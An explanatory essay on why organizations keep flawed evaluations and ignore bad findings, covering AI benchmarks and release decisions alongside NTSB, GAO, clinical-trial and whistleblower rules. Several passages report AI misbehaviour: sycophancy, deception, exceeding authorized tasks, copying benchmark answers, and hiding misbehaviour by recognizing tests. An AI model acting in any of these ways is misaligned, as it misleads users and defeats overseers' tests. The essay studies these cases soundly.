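People who use benchmarks at work often know their weaknesses. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, policy or product development. Academic researchers usually accepted a higher score as progress, and one interviewee said a paper would not get published if its method didn't beat the benchmark.

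Interviewees who worked on products were harder to convince. A low benchmark score could rule out a model, but a high one was rarely enough to decide a launch. One software developer had never seen anyone "launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, and thought the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, were "awful". Many interviewees were building their own tests to match how people would use their models.

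In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) heard similar accounts from five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those in industry evaluated their companies' systems with user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and did not use published benchmarks. One of the five thought companies often published safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign".

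Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, mostly because it would take too much time and money and nobody rewarded them for it. One had meant to keep improving his but never found out whether anyone was using it.

Five volunteers can't represent an industry, and Li and colleagues warn that people want to appear competent in interviews. Even so, these builders spoke freely about the faults of benchmarks, which we would not expect if pride were the main obstacle. Lack of time and reward explains their inaction better. But their move to private tests makes companies harder to judge, because outsiders can't check whether a private test is better than the public one or what the company did after a bad result.

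### Why people keep using benchmarks they doubt

Benchmarks also become less useful when they are saturated, meaning the best models score too close together to tell apart, or contaminated, meaning models have seen the questions or answers in training. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. By 2023, RealToxicityPrompts, which tests for offensive language, could no longer separate versions of OpenAI's GPT. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the benchmark was still widely used after 2024.

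AI developers keep using flawed tests partly because even a poor test is useful when everyone shares it. Researchers can compare a new model with older ones only if all of them were given the same test, and switching tests makes years of scores harder to interpret. A high score also brings attention, citations and customers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that growing awareness of the flaws has not made companies promote their scores any less, partly because nobody has a better alternative.

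Some companies have exploited this. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's results for its Llama 4 models had been "fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. People who do this know the scores are misleading, so they aren't deceiving themselves.

Branford and Kraft also criticize OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI, the research organization that built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and neither disclosed this until OpenAI announced a model that did well on it. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. This gave outsiders good reason to doubt the score, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

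Economics may also explain why so few people repair old benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, point out that everyone who relies on a benchmark gains when somebody checks it, but whoever does the checking pays the whole cost. In their model, society would do best if spending on validity continued until

value of one more dollar of checking to everyone = 1 dollar

whereas the producer stops when

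α × value of one more dollar of checking to everyone = 1 dollar

Here α is the share of the benefit that the producer receives. Suppose that spending I thousand dollars on checks is worth 20√I thousand dollars to all users combined. Spending $100,000 then gives the largest benefit after subtracting the cost of the checks. A producer who receives a fifth of the benefit (α = 1/5) would spend only $4,000.

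The gap in this example is large because the benefit of further checking falls slowly. When the producer stops, one more dollar of checking would still be worth $5 to everyone, and it stays worth more than $1 until spending reaches $100,000. The model also implies that upkeep gets more expensive over time. A task distinguishes AI models only if its difficulty is close to what the best ones can do, and as they improve, fewer experts can write such tasks. Esposito and Zhang did not measure how much producers underspend. But by their argument, producers would neglect benchmarks even if everyone involved were modest and fully informed.

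Finally, nobody has the job of retiring a benchmark. Benchmark builders have no custom of announcing that an old test is no longer reliable, as software developers routinely do when an old version is no longer safe to use. A doubtful test can therefore stay in use without anyone deciding to keep it, just as city departments let successful letters lapse without deciding to stop them.

### OpenAI and two coding benchmarks

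OpenAI has publicly given up on two benchmarks, and it helped create the first, SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a software project's code and a description of a real fault in it, then runs hidden tests to check whether the model's change works. Some of the descriptions were vague and some of the tests rejected correct answers, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

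OpenAI wanted the benchmark partly for safety reasons. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that a model's ability to do software engineering unaided was a key factor in judging whether it posed a medium risk of acting autonomously. A test that rejected correct work could therefore make a model look safer than it was.

By early 2026, progress on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of these tasks had serious flaws. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

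OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it reproduced a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

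OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. In July 2026, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro was broken.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 in the public part |
| Tasks that engineers examined | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Flawed tasks, as a share of the whole | At least 16% | About 30% |
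| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| OpenAI stopped recommending it | February 2026 | July 2026 |

The scores on SWE-Bench Pro were a sign that the benchmark was flawed. About 30 percent of its tasks were broken, so if no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been about 70 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of the tests were loose enough to accept incomplete work. Models may have cheated on others, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found some models copying answers from the projects' records of past changes. The firm dropped the benchmark from its rankings before OpenAI withdrew its endorsement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

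OpenAI held most of the evidence in both cases and could stop reporting its own scores, but it could not make anyone else stop. Epoch AI still lists the older benchmark, labeled "Flawed", on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Pride should have made the first withdrawal difficult for OpenAI, because its staff had built SWE-bench Verified to remove these faults and the company had to admit that many remained "despite our best efforts". OpenAI also disclosed that its own model was contaminated, which cast doubt on that model's successes.

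Competition may have influenced the timing, since a company has more reason to look for flaws in a test when it is no longer winning. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record of 80.9 percent when OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified. In July, critics accused the company of changing the test because it had lost. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news item, reported that Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had just overtaken OpenAI's model. The flaws were still real, and OpenAI published examples that others could check.

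The first audit was also lopsided because OpenAI had its engineers examine tasks that its model had failed. They were likely to find tests that rejected good work and unlikely to find tests that accepted bad work. The second audit looked for both kinds of error. Doctors who question only their low scores make the same mistake. The remedy is to decide on the checks before seeing the results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that nobody publish a ranking without an audit trail that shows known errors, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks.

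### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Researchers at Google DeepMind had more to lose when a method they had spent much of 2024 developing did badly. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out how AI models reach their answers. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which mean nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them as a sum:

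activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, each f measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. For any text, nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers hoped each pattern would correspond to one idea people could recognize, such as a request for something harmful.

No one has a list of the true ideas inside a model, so researchers could not check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. Most judged one by how closely its sum of patterns matched the model's activations and by how few patterns it needed. Neither measure shows whether the patterns are useful.

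In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind described a more practical test: detecting harmful requests, including ones that used jailbreaks (wordings that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). They compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. They trained both on about 4,000 labeled examples, then tested them on new kinds of requests and jailbreaks.

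The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would rely on a few meaningful patterns. But the probe was almost perfect and the autoencoder was clearly worse. A single pattern could not separate even the training examples. About 20 patterns together worked on familiar prompts but did markedly worse on new ones. The researchers then retrained the autoencoder on conversations, in case it had lacked relevant examples, but retraining closed only about half the gap.

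Several other groups had also found that autoencoders did no better than simple methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni, Josh Engels and colleagues, reported no consistent advantage across 113 classification tasks. Because of these findings and its own result, the DeepMind team gave the research lower priority and suggested that the whole field had invested too much in it. The team still thought the method had uses. For instance, it had quickly exposed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the researchers then removed.

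Kantamneni and Engels described how easily they could have reached a more favorable conclusion about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In one experiment, SAEs won 19.6 percent of comparisons when they used a whole text and the rival methods used only its end, but 8.7 percent when a rival could also use the whole text. They wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that this kept happening and was discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" They still looked for a stronger rival method, and that search corrected the error.

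Other researchers dispute how much these failures prove. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that autoencoders do badly when people already know which idea they want to find, but are useful for discovering ideas nobody thought to look for. One commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post thought that even a perfect autoencoder might do worse than other methods on the tasks they tested. Kantamneni and Engels replied that this mattered little to anyone who only wanted to discover ideas, but that they had hoped for something more broadly useful.

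Later evidence has mostly supported the doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the autoencoders on artificial data whose true patterns were known, and they recovered only 9 percent of those patterns. Real models may differ from artificial data, but the experiment directly tested what the method was meant to do.

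The Google DeepMind team looked back on the episode in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, and admitted "significant tactical errors". The main one was spending months improving the match between the sum and the activations without testing whether this helped with any task. The team had found that researchers can easily fool themselves, and now wanted every project to have a practical test. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision, which he once held, is probably dead.

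The researchers had produced the evidence themselves and were free to choose their next project. Honest doubt best explains their decision. They had also defined success in advance, which made a failure harder to explain away.

The team also wrote that its skills carried over to other safety problems, so its members lost no expertise by giving up the method. Bénabou expected shared denial to be strongest among people whose skills tie them to a failing project, and these researchers' skills did not tie them to theirs. Many of them could also gain respect by publishing a careful negative result, whereas an interviewer gets no such reward for admitting that interviews don't work.

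Still, the team chose to publish this decision. A group that saw similar results and carried on would have had no reason to write about it.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Impressions can also mislead people about the tools they use every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI.

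Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 percent. Afterward, they thought it had reduced it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, though with so few programmers, the true increase could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

Pride in their own skill can't easily explain why the programmers thought AI had sped them up, since learning that they worked faster without it would be flattering. They also weren't ignoring evidence, because they gave their second estimate before anyone told them the result. AI may have made the work feel easier, and they could have mistaken that ease for speed. Interviewers who heard random answers and still found the interview useful had a similar illusion. Employers therefore can't find out whether a tool saves time just by asking the people who use it.

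METR then faced evidence against its own test. It began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reported that the returning programmers took about 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones about 4 percent less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

METR also warned that both figures were probably too low. By then many programmers disliked working without AI so much that some refused to join the trial. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped less with the tasks that remained. METR concluded that AI was likely saving more time than in early 2025, but that its trial could no longer measure how much, and it began redesigning the study.

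METR had some reason to defend the method, because the first trial had brought it much attention. But METR controlled both the evidence and the decision, and it sold no product that depended on the answer. Nobody needed to feel ashamed that its trial had lost validity, either, because the cause was a change in programmers' habits.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

When the evidence concerns a model that is almost ready for release, a company risks losing customers as well as pride. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

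In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it released a new version of its model even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so the testers had no score to support their impression. The company released the new version because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

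The testers had the warning, but the people in charge of the release decided what to do with it. Their decision came partly from honest doubt about the testers' impressions. Hiring managers who overrule a test on instinct usually make worse hires, and a company has good reason to trust measurements from many users over a few experts' feelings. The mistake was one of construct validity, because users' approval reflected what they enjoyed in the moment. People enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model was likely to score well.

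Both competition and pride in their update could have made staff more willing to accept the good numbers, and we cannot separate the two motives using OpenAI's account. The company wrote that account after a public embarrassment, when it had reason to describe the episode as an understandable error. OpenAI promised afterward to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when other measures looked good.

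In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

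| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Some testers' impressions | Results of alignment tests |
| Who held it | Expert testers and release managers | OpenAI's safety staff |
| Standard for comparison | None for sycophancy | Company standards for alignment |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn | Not released |

The comparison suggests that a warning is more likely to stop a release when staff can measure the problem and compare it with a standard, but it can't prove this because much else had changed. The 2026 models were far more capable, so the same fault could do more harm, and OpenAI was under much closer public scrutiny. The problems may also have been worse. The second decision at least shows that competitive pressure does not always override a warning, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch while its rivals were releasing new models every few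 weeks.

A model can also pass a safety test for the wrong reason. The DeepMind team reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior on the company's existing alignment tests. Anthropic's researchers had an incentive to accept this flattering result, but they suspected that the model had learned to recognize tests, so they altered its activations to make it less aware of them. The rate of misbehavior then rose to about 8 percent.

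Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He blamed commercial priorities rather than the staff's self-image. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do.

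According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026), David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, reported days earlier, supports that reply in one case.

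Robinson's criticism deserves weight because the person who writes the safety reports sees results that the public does not. But people who resign in protest are not typical of the staff, and the company has a reputation to defend. To judge between them, outsiders would need to see the internal test results and know who received them and what those people did next.

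## Rules that oblige an organization to act on a finding

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days. The Secretary can accept all or part of a recommendation or refuse it, and must give a timetable for whatever is accepted and reasons for whatever is refused. The NTSB posts the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. Since 2010 the Secretary has also had to send Congress a yearly list of unfinished and refused airline recommendations, with an explanation for each missed deadline.

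### A duty to respond

A rule can require an organization to respond to findings. Findings often lapse when nobody is responsible for them, so it helps that the rule assigns someone to reply. It also lets others see when the organization hasn't responded.

The NTSB's *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report* counts 15,682 recommendations since 1967. The agency has closed 82 percent of them as acceptable, and 1,143 were still open in September 2025. But the NTSB decides what counts as acceptable, and many recommendations go to companies and states, which the 90-day rule doesn't cover.

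The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* allows a rough comparison between recipients with a legal duty to reply to its recommendations and those without one. Federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard have that duty, and of the 43 recommendations to them that the NTSB closed that year, 36 (84 percent) ended acceptably. For all other recipients, 77 of 82 (94 percent) did. The recipients with a duty to reply therefore did no better, though a federal agency may have to write a new regulation where a company only has to change a procedure.

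An agency under this duty can also refuse a recommendation for years. ADS-B In is equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB had recommended requiring it 17 times since 2006, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) turned the idea down in its official replies, The Air Current reported. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The airline pilots had 19.5 seconds of warning. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), said in *Oral Testimony before the Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that ADS-B In would have warned them 59 seconds before the collision.

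The FAA's reasons may have been legitimate, since it has to justify the cost of a new rule, while the NTSB can recommend whatever would make flying safer. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes hundreds of recommendations delayed for years while agencies debated whether the benefits outweighed the costs. Homendy answered that a receiver for a small plane costs a few hundred dollars. She also recalled that the NTSB first asked for a collision avoidance system after a 1969 crash, but the FAA required one only two decades later, when Congress ordered it to.

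The head of a federal agency that receives a recommendation from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about it. GAO then checks on progress at least once a year. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that agencies had implemented 77 percent of past recommendations in 2022, 75 percent in 2023, 70 percent in 2024 and 77 percent in 2025.

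The recovery in 2025 may not be real, because that year GAO began to give agencies five years instead of four to implement its recommendations. GAO explained that the government's problems had become more complex and often involved several agencies. That may be true, but GAO changed its measure after two years of falling results, and the managers Jordan and Audia describe also revise their standards after poor results. Unlike those managers, GAO announced the change and reported that it had still missed its target of 80 percent.

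Congress has no duty to respond to GAO's recommendations. GAO has still closed nearly 80 percent of those it has made to Congress since 2000, though it may have closed some because they were out of date. A high completion rate among organizations that must respond therefore doesn't prove that the duty caused it.

The World Bank shows how much a completion rate depends on its definition. The bank's managers used to answer each report from its Independent Evaluation Group with an action plan, and the evaluators rated their progress for four years. Edwards (2018), in *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report*, gives the results for 147 recommendations:

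| Rating | Share of the plan completed | Recommendations rated this or better |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All | 20% |
| High | 90% or more | 52% |
| Substantial | More than half | Over 90% |

The evaluators concluded that managers were failing to act on most of their advice. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, disagreed, pointing to the last row. She also complained that the evaluators made more recommendations than the bank could carry out. Many of the plans were unambitious. Five of those that followed environmental evaluations promised workshops or training, but in four cases the event never took place. Both evaluators and managers called the tracking a "box-ticking exercise".

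The World Bank dropped the action plans and their ratings in a 2019–2020 reform, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Management Action Record*. Its evaluators now assess whether a recommendation is achieving what they intended. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, made the opposite change in 2023. Its Independent Evaluation Office now rates managers on how much of their own action plan they have completed, so a manager can score well by promising little.

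United Nations agencies also require written management responses. At the UN Development Programme, managers accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation and publish the steps they plan, with dates. A high acceptance rate alone is weak evidence that managers act on recommendations, because they can agree and do nothing until somebody checks.

### Giving the judgment to someone else

A rule that only requires an organization to respond to a finding lets the people whose work is in question write the response. Other rules require an independent person to judge that response.

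Banks use statistical models to estimate things like how much they could lose on loans. In 2011 US regulators advised them to have each important model checked by people who had not built it. The current version of this advice is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other regulators. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise to understand a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These people should normally check a model before the bank first uses it, and afterwards compare its predictions with what happened.

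The guidance imposes only a weak obligation. Regulators say they will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Because banks keep their validation reports confidential, outsiders have little evidence of how often a validator's objection stops a model.

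A well-known failure occurred at JPMorgan Chase while the 2011 guidance was in force. In January 2012 a trading unit was exceeding its risk limits, and the bank adopted a new model that cut the unit's estimated risk by about half. Its model reviewers had approved the model after limited testing. The bank later investigated and found that the unit had pressed the reviewers to hurry, and that a spreadsheet error had made the risk look smaller. The unit lost about $6.2 billion that year. The reviewers were independent and had the expertise, but they lacked the standing to make the traders wait.

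In many large clinical trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts sees the results as they accumulate, while the doctors treating the patients do not. The committee can recommend stopping the trial at any time. US regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research, but research funders and drug companies commonly appoint one when patients' lives are at risk.

In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. Doctors could see on a heart monitor that the drugs suppressed these heartbeats, so every day they saw what looked like proof that they were helping. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave some patients a drug and others a placebo. In April 1989, on the advice of the trial's monitoring committee, the researchers stopped using two of the drugs, encainide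 and flecainide, without first having to persuade the doctors who prescribed them. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

These committees only advise, and a company can still describe its results too favorably. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee complained to the company and to federal officials that the figure relied on outdated data, and the officials made the complaint public within a day. Under this pressure, AstraZeneca published a slightly lower figure of 76 percent.

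### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

Monitoring committees usually use a stopping rule that the researchers wrote before the trial began, because checking the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect and a committee checks the data five times, declaring a difference whenever chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 5 percent of the time. The committee will wrongly declare a difference in about 14 percent of such trials.

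In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that demands much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced looks, the threshold at look k is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

Here z is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference.

| Look | z needed to stop | Chance of reaching it at that look if the drug does nothing |
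|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.04 | 4.1% |

Over the whole trial, the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent.

A rule like this makes it harder to revise the standard afterwards, because researchers name the main outcome in advance and state it as a number. They can't then quietly switch to another outcome or make the goal vaguer.

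Requiring researchers to publicly register a trial's main outcome beforehand may greatly reduce how often they report a benefit. In a 2015 study, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart disease treatments and prevention that a US government institute had funded. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when registration was required, only 2 did. Treatments and research methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

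Fixed rules still need someone to enforce them. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found that 58 had misreported their outcomes. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23.

A regulator can also accept a different standard after the results are in. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because a planned analysis predicted that they would fail. With more data, one of the trials looked successful. Ten of 11 outside advisers told the US Food and Drug Administration that this evidence was not good enough, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug in 2021 because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, which had not been the trials' main outcome. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would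 stop selling the drug. It was reasonable to reconsider the first result, since the early analysis had left out later data, but harder to justify approving the drug on a different outcome.

### Losing permission to operate

A medical laboratory in the United States can lose the right to perform a test if it repeatedly fails checks of its accuracy. Under a 1988 law, laboratories that perform all but the simplest tests must take part in proficiency testing. About three times a year, an approved organization sends them samples whose contents it knows, usually five for each test. For most tests, a laboratory must get at least four right. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, regulators can make it retrain its staff or stop performing that test. It may then have to pass two rounds in a row before resuming.

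When a rule requires a laboratory to act on a failed proficiency test, no manager has to agree that the laboratory is bad. The test's weakness is that staff know which samples are part of it. In 1985 Hugh Hansen and colleagues reported on 13 drug-testing laboratories that had received samples disguised as ordinary patients' urine. The laboratories missed many of the drugs, and the researchers concluded that staff took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

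Laboratories can also cheat by sending the samples to another laboratory. The law forbids this, and for years the penalty was so automatic that a clerk's mistake could close a hospital laboratory. In 2012, Congress gave regulators more discretion over the penalty.

The blood-testing company Theranos evaded proficiency testing by running the test samples on other manufacturers' machines, while it tested some patients' blood on its own unreliable device. Tyler Shultz, a young employee, noticed this and wrote to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name in 2014. An official replied that what he described was a form of cheating. Erika Cheung, a former employee, complained to federal regulators in 2015. They inspected the company's California laboratory, and in 2016 they revoked its certificate and barred the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, from running a laboratory for two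 years. The penalty was strong enough to end the testing, but regulators needed insiders to alert them to the problem.

### Asking a court to decide

American judges decide whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. They have no deadline for reconsidering a method when new research appears. A defendant usually has to object, and judges often rely on earlier courts' decisions to admit the same kind of evidence.

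In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed whether studies had shown how often examiners make mistakes when they compare patterns such as fingerprints, marks on bullets and bite marks. It accepted fingerprint comparison but warned that errors were more common than jurors might expect. It found only one well-designed study of matching bullets to guns. It concluded that bite-mark comparison was not valid and was unlikely to become so. In an earlier exercise, 39 certified dentists had looked at photographs of 100 injuries. There were only four injuries for which all the dentists agreed that there was enough evidence to give an opinion.

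Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the Justice Department would not adopt the council's recommendations on what courts should admit. The National District Attorneys Association attacked the report, and many examiners argued that the council had ignored relevant studies. Examiners had professional pride at stake, but prosecutors also had old convictions to defend. The examiners' complaint was partly reasonable, because the council counted only studies of a particular design. Researchers have since run more studies of that design on firearms. In some, examiners made false matches about 1 percent of the time, though critics object that examiners often avoided an answer by calling the comparison inconclusive.

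Most courts continued to admit firearms evidence, though some limited what an examiner could claim. Maryland's highest court ruled in 2023 that an examiner should not have told a jury, without qualification, that particular bullets came from the defendant's gun.

Texas created a Forensic Science Commission in 2005 to investigate complaints about forensic work. In 2016, before the council reported, the commission recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until research supported them. It had investigated the method after a complaint about the case of Steven Chaney, who spent more than 25 years in prison for murder after a dentist testified that there was a one-in-a-million chance that someone else had left the bite. A 2013 Texas law lets prisoners challenge convictions that relied on discredited science, and the state's highest criminal court declared Chaney innocent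 in 2018. But the commission could only advise judges about bite marks, and the law helps only prisoners who bring a case.

The commission was also vulnerable to politics, because officials it might embarrass could replace its members. In 2009 it was about to hear from an expert who had criticized the arson evidence against Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed in 2004. Two days before the meeting, Governor Rick Perry replaced the chairman and two other members, and the new chairman canceled the meeting.

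### Protecting people who report a suppressed finding

All these rules depend on someone outside the organization learning the result. Bénabou's model suggests that groups will promise to protect dissenters and later want to silence them, so the protection needs to come from someone who can hold the group to it. Whistleblower laws try to provide that protection.

Managers may not punish US federal employees for reporting illegal conduct, gross waste or a specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress extended this protection to employees who report censorship of research or technical information in certain serious cases. A 2002 law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. They have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department if their employer retaliates.

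Legal protection often fails employees who report wrongdoing. Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of the 2002 law, employees won only 3.6 percent of the Labor Department's initial decisions. Some of the complaints were probably weak, but officials also read the law narrowly. In a 2010 article, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 large corporate frauds. Of the employees they could identify as having exposed a fraud, 82 percent lost their jobs, left under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Shultz's family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers after Theranos identified him.

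Rewarding whistleblowers may work better than only protecting them. Someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Such rewards are common in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees had exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

Whistleblower laws would do little about most findings that organizations ignore. An employee who reports that a sales course or an interview doesn't work has usually not revealed a crime or a danger to anyone. These laws also protect only the employee, so the organization can keep the employee and still ignore the finding.

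### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What happens after a bad result | Best evidence that it works | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The recipient accepts or refuses in writing, within 90 days for US transport | NTSB and GAO completion rates of roughly 70 to 80%, without a good comparison | Refusals, delay and easy promises |
| Independent validation | An outsider to the project recommends a change, or a halt | The 1989 halt to two heart drugs | The validator lacks standing |
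| Advance decision rule | The researchers apply the threshold they set earlier | Fewer favorable trials after registration | Nobody enforces it |
| Loss of permission | The regulator bars a laboratory from a test | The sanctions against Theranos | Special treatment of test samples |
| Outside adjudication | A judge decides, if a party objects | Chaney's release and exoneration | Precedent and political pressure |
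| Whistleblower protection | The employee can tell an outsider | More exposure where the law offers rewards | Retaliation |

### When pressure makes things worse

The main objection to these rules is that pressure may make people more defensive, teach them to produce paperwork or lead them to corrupt the measure. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group made a version of this objection about the bank in *Learning from Evaluation*, arguing that the bank failed to learn because learning had "taken a backseat to accountability".

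Research on process accountability suggests that people are most likely to be defensive when they must answer for a choice they have already made. Regulators can reduce this defensiveness by separating the search for causes from punishment. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA program can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA. Such leniency suits honest mistakes, but not fraud like that at Theranos.

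Organizations can comply only on paper when a rule gives them credit for replying to a finding or writing a plan, whether or not they then change anything. The remedy is for someone else to check the outcome, but the rule also has to require the right change. Federal grant conditions pushed school districts to drop D.A.R.E., for example, but didn't ensure that the replacement was better.

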